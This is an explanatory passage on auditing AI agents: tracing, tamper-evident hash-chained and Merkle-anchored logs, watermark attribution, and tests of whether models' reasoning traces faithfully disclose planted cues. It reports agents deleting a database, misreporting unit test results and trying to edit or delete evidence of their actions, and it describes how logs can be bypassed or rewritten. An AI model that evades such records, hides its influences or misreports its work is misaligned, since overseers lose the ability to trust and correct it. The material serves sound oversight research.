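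The same capture point can also be used to block operations. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that intercepts system calls before the kernel executes them, so a denied operation never takes effect. The system handles network requests through a separate proxy. If a tool gateway allowed a script that then tried to delete a file, such a system could block the deletion and record the attempt.

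### Spans and parent links

An investigator with records from several capture points has to join them up. Engineers already do this for web services with distributed tracing, where the basic unit is the span. A span records one operation, with its name, start and end times, and descriptive attributes. It also carries its own identifier, the identifier of the whole trace, and usually the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. For the vol-7 deletion, the spans might be:

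- Span A: the monitoring agent's run (no parent)
- Span B: the operations agent's run (parent A)
- Span C: a call to the model (parent B)
- Span D: the delete_volume tool call (parent B)
- Span E: the request to the storage system (parent D)

An investigator can follow the parent links from E back to the monitoring agent. The link from B to A exists only if the monitoring agent's message carried its trace and span identifiers and the operations agent's software adopted them. This is called context propagation, which is unrelated to the context that the model reads. If the software ignores the identifiers, it starts a new trace and the two runs look unrelated. The same thing happens when a person copies one agent's output into another agent's chat window.

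Parent links show which operation started another, but not what information influenced it. For example, the runbook misled the operations agent, but the span for retrieving the runbook would be a sibling of the deletion, not its parent. An ordinary parent identifier is also just a number that the calling program supplies, unlike the digest in the Flight Recorder's delegation field.

### OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions

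OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains common formats for traces and other monitoring data. Its semantic conventions set standard names for spans and their attributes, so one company's analysis tool can read another's traces. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, says the project had conventions for web requests and database calls but none for invoking an agent. OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions now cover model calls, agents, workflows, tools and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools.

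OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, where they still had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, software built for version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing its old format unless the operator opts in to the new one. Two agents in the same company may therefore record the same kind of event under different names, and a search for one name will miss events recorded under the other.

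The default settings matter more to an auditor. Recording the text of prompts and model output is optional, and Greptime notes that operators must turn it on. Without that text, a trace can still show which model the agent called, when, and how many tokens (the units of text that models process) it used. This is enough to investigate a slow or expensive run, but not to determine whether Lemkin's warnings were in the context or what the operations agent read about vol-7 in the runbook.

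This default makes sense because prompts can contain customers' personal data and are often very long. But it means an operator can adopt the standard, collect many traces and still have no record of what information the agent acted on. Many operators also keep only a sample of their traces to save money, and the sample may not include the run that went wrong.

### What agent projects record in practice

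*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a survey of the software that surrounds the model in an agent, found no logging of security events in 40% of projects. Another 20% kept structured logs with details such as times and user identities, and only 5% had audit trails designed to reveal tampering. The survey assessed what the software provides, so operators who add their own gateway or tracer may have better records than these figures suggest.

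Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) that produced 617 security findings. The scanner, Agent Audit, examined the code without running it and classed 269 of the findings as critical. Of all the findings, 64% concerned tool functions that accept input from the model without validating it.

This is only indirect evidence about auditability, because an insecure function that runs any command the model supplies may still log every command, and a secure function may log nothing. Nian and colleagues argue that security is a prerequisite, because a system with unvalidated inputs cannot produce trustworthy records. That is plausible when an attacker could use the flaw to reach the log, but much less plausible when the log is on another machine. The shell commands described earlier affect auditability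 more directly, since a tool that accepts arbitrary scripts can perform many actions under one log entry.

Nian and colleagues also call the result a lower bound on the problem, but some of the findings may be false. When they ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic triage classed 615 of 680 findings (90.4%) as likely false positives. Most of these arose from OpenClaw's deliberately permissive plug-in design, so the same rate may not apply to the six projects. Only 134 of the original 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the scan is proxy evidence and that their group built the scanner. The survey's 40% is a better guide to how often audit trails are missing.

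### Actions that never reach the recorder

Every capture point can miss actions, and a missing action is much harder to detect than an altered record. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and one bypasses the gateway. The recorder numbers the other 99 from 1 to 99 and protects them cryptographically. Nobody has changed those entries and the numbering has no gap, so the log passes every integrity check.

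Incompleteness is the main unsolved weakness of agent audit trails. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal of the Flight Recorder, which guarantees the integrity of the events it receives but not that it receives them all. It groups events into batches and can detect a missing batch, but the log alone can't reveal that someone suppressed a single event before it entered a batch. When a vendor promises a tamper-evident log of "every tool call", that may mean every call the agent made or only those that passed through the vendor's product.

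An operator can reduce the problem by closing the other routes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* restricts the agent's outgoing network traffic to named destinations. An operator can also keep the tools' passwords in the gateway, so that the agent's direct calls fail. This works well for a database or a payment service, but it is harder for a coding agent, which needs a command line and can do a lot there without using the network.

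The other approach is to compare the log with a second record that the agent cannot write to. If the storage provider lists 41 deletions and the gateway lists 40, the shop knows that either one deletion bypassed the gateway or the recorder failed. The comparison's usefulness depends on how complete the second record is. Many services log deletions but not reads, so an agent that copied customer data without permission might appear in neither log.

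### Attested hardware

Both remedies still require an outside auditor to trust the operator, who could switch off the recorder before a sensitive run. As future work, Bindschaedler and colleagues propose running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The processor measures the program's code and signs the measurement, a process called attestation. An auditor can then check remotely that the gateway ran the same code as a published version.

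Attestation would make it harder to secretly replace or modify the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that an attacker could still steal the key that signs the measurement, or use a side channel outside the protected area. A more ordinary problem is that attestation identifies the code in the gateway but does not detect routes around it, so even an unmodified gateway will miss an action that goes straight to the database.

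Attestation would help much more if the tools also refused calls that didn't come through an attested gateway. For example, the storage system could require a password that only an attested gateway can obtain. Even then, the gateway would record the script an agent submits, but not necessarily everything the script does. And if the gateway's published code leaves out the approver's identity, the record will lack it even when attestation confirms that the gateway ran that code.

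### Recovering evidence without logs

Sometimes there is no log, only the agents' final text, perhaps because someone pasted it into an email. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical mark in each agent's writing. The method has to be in place before the agents write anything.

Each agent has its own secret key. Before the agent draws a token, its software slightly shifts the model's scores for the possible tokens, in a pattern set by the key and the preceding few tokens. An auditor who holds all the keys can later calculate a score x_j(a) for each token j and agent a, which tends to be higher if agent a wrote the token. A single token reveals almost nothing, so the auditor averages over a window of w tokens:

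f(t, a) = (x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + … + x_{t+w−1}(a)) ÷ w

The auditor looks for points where the leading agent's advantage changes, divides the text there, and assigns each stretch to the agent with the highest scores. In tests with four to six agents, this method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent, while two general-purpose language models working from the text alone stayed below 33%. The method beat the better of two ordinary watermarking schemes, which used a separate key for each agent, by only 2 to 7 percentage points in each setting.

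A second experiment tested a harder task, identifying which agent caused a run to fail. With the agents' names in the transcript, existing methods were right between 35% and 54% of the time. Without the names, their accuracy fell to between 0% and 4.2%. Using the hidden marks to restore the names raised it to between 21.5% and 24.5%. These figures are not comparable with the earlier figure of about 85%, which was for working out who wrote each passage.

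Nian, Cao and colleagues call this usable attribution. It might help an engineer decide where to look first, but an auditor who relied on it would blame the wrong agent about three times out of four. The method also requires every agent's operator to cooperate in advance and to control how the model samples tokens, which customers of a hosted model often can't do. Heavy rewriting erodes the marks, and the team did not test whether someone could forge them.

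The marks exist only in text that a model generates. If the shop lost its log of the vol-7 deletion, the marks might show which agent wrote the incident report, but not which agent deleted the volume.

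## Protecting records against later alteration

An auditor usually reads a log weeks or months after the recorder wrote it, and someone may have changed it in between. Suppose nobody had approved the deletion of vol-7, so the recorder wrote "none" in the approval field. If someone later changed "none" to "ops-3", the on-call engineer's account, the violation would look like a compliant deletion.

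The shop, which operates the log, might alter it if customers were suing over lost orders. An intruder who broke into the machine might alter it to shift the blame. The agent could also alter it if its tools can write to the disk that holds the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that investigators of a 2026 incident documented agents' attempts to spoof, edit or delete evidence in their transcripts.

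Bindschaedler and colleagues list four operations that a protected log should reveal:

- Edit: someone changes "none" to "ops-3".
- Delete: someone removes the record of the deletion.
- Reorder: someone moves an approval from 02:20 ahead of the command that ran at 02:14.
- Fork: the operator keeps two logs that agree until 02:09 and differ afterwards, and shows one to its insurer and the other to the customers' lawyers.

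Cryptography can't stop the owner of a computer from changing its files. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) therefore aim only to detect changes, so engineers call such logs tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof.

### From one record to a chain

A digest depends on the exact bytes of a record. Two programs might write the same event with its fields in a different order, or write 800 as 800.0, and get unrelated digests. A verifier would then report tampering where there was none. To avoid this, the recorder first converts each event to a single agreed form, which is called canonical serialisation. The Flight Recorder uses CBOR, a binary format, with fixed rules for field order and number encoding. Bindschaedler and colleagues preferred it to the more common text format JSON, where decimals and accented characters can cause problems. Brömme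 accepts a standardised form of JSON but wants equally explicit rules for timestamps, redactions and attachments.

The recorder then calculates the digest, typically with the SHA-256 function, which turns a record of any length into 32 bytes. There is no publicly known way to find two records with the same SHA-256 digest. But a digest stored beside its record offers little protection, because whoever edits the record can also recalculate the digest.

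A hash chain makes this harder by including in each record e_i the digest of the record before it:

prev_i = H(e_{i−1})

The chain can be worked out by hand with a toy digest that combines two numbers by multiplying the first by 3 and the second by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. In this example, the vol-7 run produced four records whose contents have the digests 12, 47, 85 and 39. Each link combines the previous link with the digest of the new record, starting from 0. The link for record 2 is 81, so the calculation for record 3 is 3 × 81 + 7 × 85 = 838, which gives a link of 38.

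| Record | Digest of contents | Link | Link after someone edits record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disk usage checked | 12 | 84 | 84 |
| 2. Runbook retrieved | 47 | 81 | 81 |
| 3. vol-7 deleted | 85 (58 after the edit) | 38 | 49 |
| 4. Result reported | 39 | 87 | 20 |

Record 4 contains the original third link, 38. A verifier who recalculates that link from the edited record gets 49, and the mismatch reveals the edit. Swapping records 3 and 4 would also change the links, because the rule multiplies its two inputs by different numbers.

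The chain has two weaknesses. First, no record contains the fourth link, 87, until the recorder writes a fifth record, so someone could edit or remove record 4 without causing a mismatch. Second, and more seriously, anyone who can rewrite the whole file can edit record 3, recalculate every later link and leave a chain that passes the check. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), an article on an open-source recorder for agents, gives the example of an operator who deletes the records of an embarrassing Tuesday and re-seals the chain. To detect this, the verifier needs something the editor couldn't recalculate, either a secret the editor lacks or a copy of a link held by someone else.

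### Keys and signatures

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, found a cheap way to use a secret. They had described it the year before in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logging machine shares a starting key A_0 with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for each record, and then replaces the key with its digest and erases the old one:

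A_{j+1} = H(A_j)

An intruder who breaks in after record j finds A_{j+1} and can calculate every later key. The intruder can't forge the code on an earlier record, because that would require an earlier key and nobody can run the digest function backwards to get one. The trusted machine still has A_0, so it can calculate every key and check every record.

This design works well against an intruder who arrives partway through, but not against an operator who was dishonest from the start, because that operator could have kept a copy of A_0. It also limits who can check the log, since anyone with A_0 can forge records as well as verify them.

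Digital signatures remove the second problem. The recorder signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Aegis gateway signs each of its chained records in this way. Nian and colleagues put signatures at the top of a scale of integrity:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them.
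- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries.
- Level 3: the recorder signs entries or batches.

They write that level 3 lets third parties verify a log without relying on the original system. This seems too generous when the operator holds the private key, because the operator can rewrite the log and sign the new version. A level 2 log whose latest link is sent to a regulator every hour would give the regulator better protection against changes by the operator than a level 3 log with its key on the operator's server. Zhao and colleagues are stricter. To check a claim that logs are "complete and tamper-proof", they require keys and a checkpoint held by another party, and even then they think an auditor cannot establish that the logs are "tamper-proof".

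Nian and colleagues point out that a signature can't show that nobody altered a record before it was signed. If an operator signs its logs only when an auditor asks for them, the signatures protect against changes by the auditor, but not against earlier changes by the operator or anyone else.

Signatures can also weaken with age. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. The companies did not name the algorithms, so operators can't yet tell whether their log signatures are at risk. If a signature scheme fails, anyone could forge a signed record and backdate it. Operators who must keep records for years should probably add a post-quantum signature or a new timestamp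 to their old logs now, while the existing signatures still count as evidence. A digest that an outside party already holds would remain useful as long as the digest function remains secure.

### Merkle trees and epoch roots

Hash chains are slow to check because, to show that one record belongs to a chain, the operator has to supply a digest for every record between it and a link that the auditor trusts. Crosby and Wallach put the size of this proof at 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million. Their own design, based on a Merkle tree, needs about 3 kilobytes.

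A Merkle tree combines digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one digest remains. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains it with four records, and the same layout works here. With the toy rule, 12 and 47 give 65, 85 and 39 give 28, and 65 and 28 give 91:

```
            91
          /    \
        65      28
       /  \    /  \
     12   47  85   39
```

The top number, 91, is the root. If the auditor already has it and wants to check the record of the deletion, the shop supplies that record and two other numbers, 39 and 65. The auditor calculates the record's digest (85), combines it with 39 to get 28, and combines 65 with 28 to get 91. The shop doesn't have to reveal the other three records. If someone had edited the record, its digest would be 58, and the auditor would get 47 and then 24 instead of 91.

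Each additional level doubles the number of records a tree can hold and adds one digest to the proof. Seven levels are enough for 128 records, so a proof for one record among 100 takes seven digests, or 224 bytes with SHA-256.

An attacker might try to pass off a pair of digests from the middle of the tree as a record. The IETF's specification for public logs of website certificates prevents this by putting a 0 byte in front of each record and a 1 byte in front of each pair before hashing. When the number of records is not a power of two, the Flight Recorder repeats the last digest, so a batch of three records has the same root as a batch of four in which the last record appears twice. The sequence numbers in the records would expose the repetition, but only if a verifier checks them.

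The Flight Recorder builds a separate tree for each batch of events, which it calls an epoch, and links the batches in a second chain. If M_t is the root of the tree for batch t, the epoch root is

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

where ‖ means joining the two values end to end. The first batch has no predecessor, so the recorder uses a string of zeros. In the toy example, M_0 is 91 and R_0 is 3 × 91 + 7 × 0 = 273, or 73. If the next batch has the root 45, then R_1 is 3 × 45 + 7 × 73 = 646, or 46. Someone who keeps only the number 46 can detect a change to any record in either batch, or the loss of the whole first batch. The real value is 32 bytes long, however many events came before it. Placing that value somewhere outside the operator's control is known as anchoring.

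Crosby and Wallach use a single tree that keeps growing. Their logger can prove with a few dozen digests that today's tree contains last year's unchanged. With separate batches, an auditor who kept R_10 and now sees R_1000 would need the 990 batch roots in between, which is still only about 32 kilobytes. The more important lesson from their paper is that a log is tamper-evident only if someone regularly audits it, because an operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular root can tamper with the events under it.

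### The Flight Recorder's detection tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers on a synthetic log of 10,000 events in batches of 100. They made each kind of change at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its end, and ran the verifier after every change.

| Change | No chain | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | With external anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
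| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The verifier raised no false alarms. The 90% means that it caught edits at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed the edit to the log's last event because no later event contains that event's digest. The 90% therefore depends on which positions the team chose. The detection rate for single edits would have been 99.99% if the team had tested all 10,000 positions, and zero if it had tested only the last. An attacker who has just done something incriminating is likely to care most about the last few records, and deleting all of them together leaves a shorter but valid chain.

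Merkle batching closed this gap because the recorder had stored a digest of the last event when it completed the batch. The log's length was a multiple of 100, so its last event fell in a completed batch. In a log of 10,050 events, only the chain would protect the last 50 until the batch filled or the recorder closed it early.

The changes in these tests were also crude. The verifier could catch an edit in the middle of the chain only because the later links still had their original values. An attacker who controls the machine would recalculate the links and the batch roots, and a verifier with no outside record to check against would accept the result. So the 100% in the third column doesn't apply to a determined operator, and the 100% in the last column applies only to batches whose roots the operator has already anchored.

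Only anchoring protects against a fork, where a log has two conflicting versions, because each version is consistent on its own. To detect the fork, someone has to compare the two versions or compare one of them with a root that the operator published earlier.

The percentages in the table all follow from the construction, so a reader could have worked them out without running the tests. The tests were still a useful check for bugs in the code. The speed measurements were more informative. The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain JSON logging. Writing the eight-field records in CBOR, before any hashing, took only 6, so structured records were faster to write than plain JSON. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to build a tree and sign its root. Either delay would be negligible for most agents.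 The team confirmed the pattern on recordings of a real coding agent, though these contained only 38 events.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

The choice of anchor matters more than the choice of data structure, because it determines whom an outsider has to believe.

| Anchor | How it works | Whom or what the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The recorder writes to a medium that nobody can overwrite | Whoever has custody of the medium |
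| Signed digests | A key holder signs a digest of the log at intervals | The key holder |
| Timestamping authority | An outside service signs the digest together with the time | The service's key and clock |
| Transparency log | An outside service adds the digest to a public, append-only Merkle tree | The log's operator, and those who check it |
| Public blockchain | A network of computers stores the digest | The network, to stay available and not reverse old entries |

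Write-once storage is the only method in the table that can prevent deletion as well as reveal it. Schneier and Kelsey mention recordable discs and paper printouts, and note that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. A printout is hard for an intruder to alter over a network, but the operator can still destroy it. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, where the operator itself wants an accurate record.

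Signed digests suit a customer who trusts the supplier. For example, Amazon's cloud service signs digests of its customers' activity logs, which protects the logs against alteration by a customer's own staff, but not by Amazon if the two are in a dispute.

Transparency logs reduce how much people must trust a single company. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a log issues a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts, and anyone holding that timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log can't supply the proof, the holder has evidence against it. The log's operator could still show different trees to different people, so Crosby and Wallach have auditors exchange the roots they receive. Their guarantee depends on at least one auditor being honest.

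A simpler version may be enough for many agents. Zorz describes a witness outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of records and the latest link in the chain. A customer can use those two values to detect whether the log has been rewritten or shortened. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, plans to sell such a service, so he has an interest in recommending it, but the reasoning is sound.

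A blockchain is mainly useful in disputes between companies that never agreed on a log, such as when one company's agent delegates a task to another's and the task causes damage. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is the only one of these anchors that needs no prior agreement about whose infrastructure to trust. The digest also survives if the operator goes out of business, and anyone with the record and its proof can check it.

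This advantage is limited because the verifier still needs to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and the operator supplies that information separately. An operator could run two recorders under two accounts and give each counterparty a different account. Both histories would match their anchors, and the counterparties would discover the fork only if they compared accounts. The blockchain also holds only digests, so if the operator loses or withholds the records, a verifier can tell that a log existed but not what it contained. Brömme, who also favours blockchains, adds that the order of entries on the chain can reflect fees and network delays instead of the order of events, so the recorder must number the events itself.

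Parties that can agree on a neutral log should use one. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler in that case, and they didn't test their system against either. Most companies whose agents deal with each other regularly already have a contract, which could name a log in one clause. A blockchain makes more sense for agents that find and use outside services during a run, if each service publicly lists its recorder's account.

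### Records written after a break-in

All of these methods protect only the entries written before an attacker takes control of the logging machine. Schneier and Kelsey observe that no security measure can protect later entries, because the attacker can make the machine write anything. Those entries will have correct links, valid codes and genuine signatures, since the attacker has the current keys. An auditor who learns that an intruder took over the machine at 02:00 can rely on the anchored records from before then but should treat later ones as if the intruder had written them.

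Records from shortly before the break-in are also at risk if the recorder hasn't yet sent their digest elsewhere. With batches of 100 and one event per second, a record can wait up to 100 seconds. The Cursor agent wiped PocketOS's database in about nine seconds, so an agent with write access to the log could alter all the records of a similar incident before the recorder sends their digest.

An anchor shows only that a digest existed by a certain time, so an operator can also deliberately delay anchoring for a week to gain a week to rewrite the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest having an outside party watch for late anchors.

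The obvious remedy is to send every record to another machine immediately. Schneier and Kelsey say that with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted machine, the problem they address wouldn't arise. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) report in *HARDLOG* that doing this for logs of an operating system's activity slows the monitored machine prohibitively, so existing systems protect those logs in batches, for example after tens of seconds. Gandhi and colleagues (2023) found that the same inefficiency kept existing systems from recording the vast majority of attack events.

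Tool calls are far less frequent than system calls, and an agent typically waits seconds for its model between tool calls. An operator could therefore have the gateway hold each destructive call until another machine has confirmed the record of the request. This would add a few milliseconds to the call on a local network, and it would prevent the agent from deleting a volume and then altering the record of its request. The result would still be recorded only after the call, so an intruder might suppress that record.

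### Whether a record was true when written

A valid chain shows that nobody changed the records after the recorder wrote them, or at least after the last anchor. It can't show that an event reached the recorder or that a record was accurate. Brömme describes a compromised logging pipeline that suppresses a real message and anchors a harmless substitute, which passes every later check.

Records can be false even without an intruder. If the shop's approval software fills in the name of the engineer on duty without waiting for an answer, the recorder will chain, sign and anchor an approval that never happened. The signed approvals that Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend would make this much harder, as long as only the engineer holds the signing key.

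The Replit agent misreported the results of unit tests. If Replit had chained and anchored the agent's messages, Lemkin could have proved exactly what the agent told him and when, but the reported results would still have been false.

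## Using the agent's own reasoning as an explanation

Suppose again that the runbook had listed vol-1 and the agent had still proposed to delete vol-7. The record's eight fields would not show why, so the engineer would turn to whatever the model wrote before it acted. Current models often write a lot, and OpenAI says its reasoning models produce between a few hundred and tens of thousands of tokens per response. This text may not give the real reason for the action, but it is easy to read it that way because it sounds like someone thinking aloud.

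### Three texts that look alike in a log

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. The model draws the reasoning z_t first, and then draws the action with that reasoning in front of it:

z_t ~ p(z | c_t)

a_t ~ p(a | c_t, z_t)

In the second line, the action can depend on the reasoning, so a trace might explain it. But the action can also depend directly on the context c_t, so a sentence in a retrieved document could change the action without appearing in the trace. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which concerns models that control physical machines, treats a model as faithful only if it produces its action through the trace rather than alongside it. For a driving model to be faithful, replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right" in its trace must make the car turn right.

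A provider's summary is a shortened version of the trace, produced by a second model. The model that acted never receives it, so the summary cannot have influenced the action.

When an agent is asked to justify an action afterwards, it generates new text from a later context that contains the action, its result and the question. The Replit agent's account of itself was produced this way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt models' explanations of their decisions: models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, asking for an explanation before the decision can change the decision, and a model may give a coherent but misleading account because it hallucinates or tends to agree with the user.

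For the original deletion of vol-7, the three texts might look like this:

| Text | Written by | Written when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The agent's model | Before the proposal | "Runbook lists vol-7 as left over. vol-3 is old too but has recent writes, so skip it. Delete vol-7." |
| Summary | A different model | From the trace | "Compared old volumes and chose vol-7." |
| Justification | The agent's model | An hour later, when asked | "I deleted vol-7 because the runbook identified it as unused." |

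All three are plausible, and a log with one field called "reasoning" could hold any of them. Only the trace shows that the model considered vol-3 and rejected it because of recent writes. The engineer would want to know this, because the model apparently never checked vol-7 for recent writes. A recorder should therefore label each text with the model that wrote it and whether it was written before or after the action.

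### What deployers can obtain in late 2026

Companies that use the leading hosted models can get summaries and justifications, but not the raw trace. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw text. An operator can request a summary, but newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return an empty field by default. The operator pays for the hidden tokens either way. On several models, a request to write out the internal reasoning in the answer may be refused. A test feature returns the short progress notes that some models write between tool calls, such as a sentence naming a confirmed bug and the file the model is about to edit.

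OpenAI also hides reasoning tokens from users of its API, although it reports how many the model used. An older OpenAI guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, explains that users see only summaries of the reasoning "for safety". Google's *Gemini thinking* says that developers similarly receive only the final output unless they turn on summaries.

All three companies do return the reasoning in a form the operator cannot read. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted representations of the model's reasoning, which the operator's software sends back with later requests so the model can continue where it left off. An operator could archive these representations, but an investigator would need the provider's help to read them.

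An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can log the model's full reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can return this reasoning from OpenAI's open-weight models, and notes that its hosted models don't offer it. A routine upgrade may also change what an operator can log. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models returned a summary. An engineer comparing runs from before and after that upgrade would be comparing full reasoning with summaries.

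### Testing faithfulness with a planted cue

Nobody can read off from a trace what it leaves out. Researchers get around this by planting an influence themselves and checking whether the model reports it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, carried out the test in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
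3. Keep the case only if the answer changed and the new answer is the one the cue pointed to.
4. Check whether the reasoning in the second run acknowledges the cue.

Faithfulness rate = kept cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the cue ÷ all kept cases

Suppose a tester tries this on 200 questions. The answer stays the same on 130, changes to the cued answer on 60, and changes to another answer on 10. The tester discards the 130, where the cue had no visible effect, and the 10, where the cue does not explain the change. If the reasoning mentions the professor in 42 of the remaining 60 cases, the faithfulness rate is 42 ÷ 60, or 70%.

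The remaining 18 cases are undisclosed influences, which make up 9% of all 200 questions. A second model might follow the cue only 10 times and mention it in 5 of those cases. Its faithfulness rate would be lower, at 50%, but it would have only 5 undisclosed influences, or 2.5% of all questions. The second model is probably better for an operator, even though its reasoning is less faithful when a cue sways it.

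The test can catch a model leaving something out, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the trace is faithful. A trace that mentions the professor may still omit influences the tester didn't plant, and the mention doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning affected the answer.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this type in 2023. According to Young, they planted biases in models' prompts, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The biases influenced the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

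Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a long trace is faithful. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but disclosed doing so less than 2% of the time.

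Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relation to size. It was 79.4% when models were given an answer supposedly taken from a database without authorisation, but only 35.5% when they were told they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. The lower figure is worrying for agents, which constantly read their own earlier output.

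These percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgments are counted. The 69.7% figure was judged by a single language model, while a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models gave 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A vendor's claim of "90% faithful reasoning" is therefore of little use to a customer unless the vendor also specifies the hints and the judge.

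Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and the final answer separately. On average, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, and the final answer mentioned it in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they had recognised, but that seems too strong, since the prompt asked them to select one answer and didn't ask what had influenced them. The gap still matters to deployers of hosted models, who always receive the answer but seldom the reasoning.

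The newest large test more closely matches how agents get information. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*, gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, such as the user's political leanings. They put identically worded clues in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. Some clues were plain summaries, while others were raw emails, chat messages or browsing history from which the model had to infer the preference. The team counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the clue.

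All 15 models stated this decision less often when the clue came from a tool, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Undisclosed tailoring, as a share of all cases with a clue, was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results on every model. Models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. A second judge from a different company gave higher rates for every model but reproduced the main pattern.

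Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably fix this. When Gema and colleagues tried it, the gap in undisclosed tailoring between tool results and user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about clues in the user's message.

The runbook in the vol-7 case also reached the agent as a raw document through a tool, so the trace may well be least complete about the kind of influence engineers most need to identify. But the experiment was not a full agent run, because the researchers wrote the tool call and the models gave opinions instead of taking actions. An agent following a written procedure might be more likely to cite it than a chatbot is to disclose that it is flattering a user.

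### Explanations from a second model

Some operators ask a separate model to explain an agent's actions as they happen. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tried this with a simulated agent that tracked German electricity demand and adjusted generation. The agent was a statistical program whose beliefs the researchers could read directly. At each step, one of three language models received the agent's readings, forecast and action, and wrote a sentence explaining the action.

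The team then added 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten steps, which moved the agent's estimate by up to 490 megawatts. There was no mention of a problem in any of the 30 explanations. In one case the true demand was 52,180 megawatts, but the agent received a reading of 52,780. GPT-4o's explanation, which was consistent with the false reading, was that demand had risen slightly above the forecast and that the agent's increase in generation was routine.

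When the agent adjusted generation in the wrong direction despite having a better option, the explainers justified the action in 80% to 95% of cases (20 per model). Raval and colleagues treat these rates as upper bounds because they prompted the explainers to say why the agent had chosen the action and to avoid the mathematics. They also note that the agent's estimate moved by only about 0.9% of grid capacity, and they did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught the false readings. The explainers they name, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are old models. Newer ones with a neutral prompt would probably do better, but they would still have only the agent's data, so adding a second sensor would help an operator catch a faulty one more than adding a second model would.

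### When the action depends on the reasoning

Cue tests may make a model's written reasoning look less informative than it is. If the prompt says a professor favors an answer, the model can adopt that answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write anything about the professor. On harder tasks, where the model can't reach the right action in one pass, it has to write down intermediate steps and use them, so those steps are part of the cause of the action.

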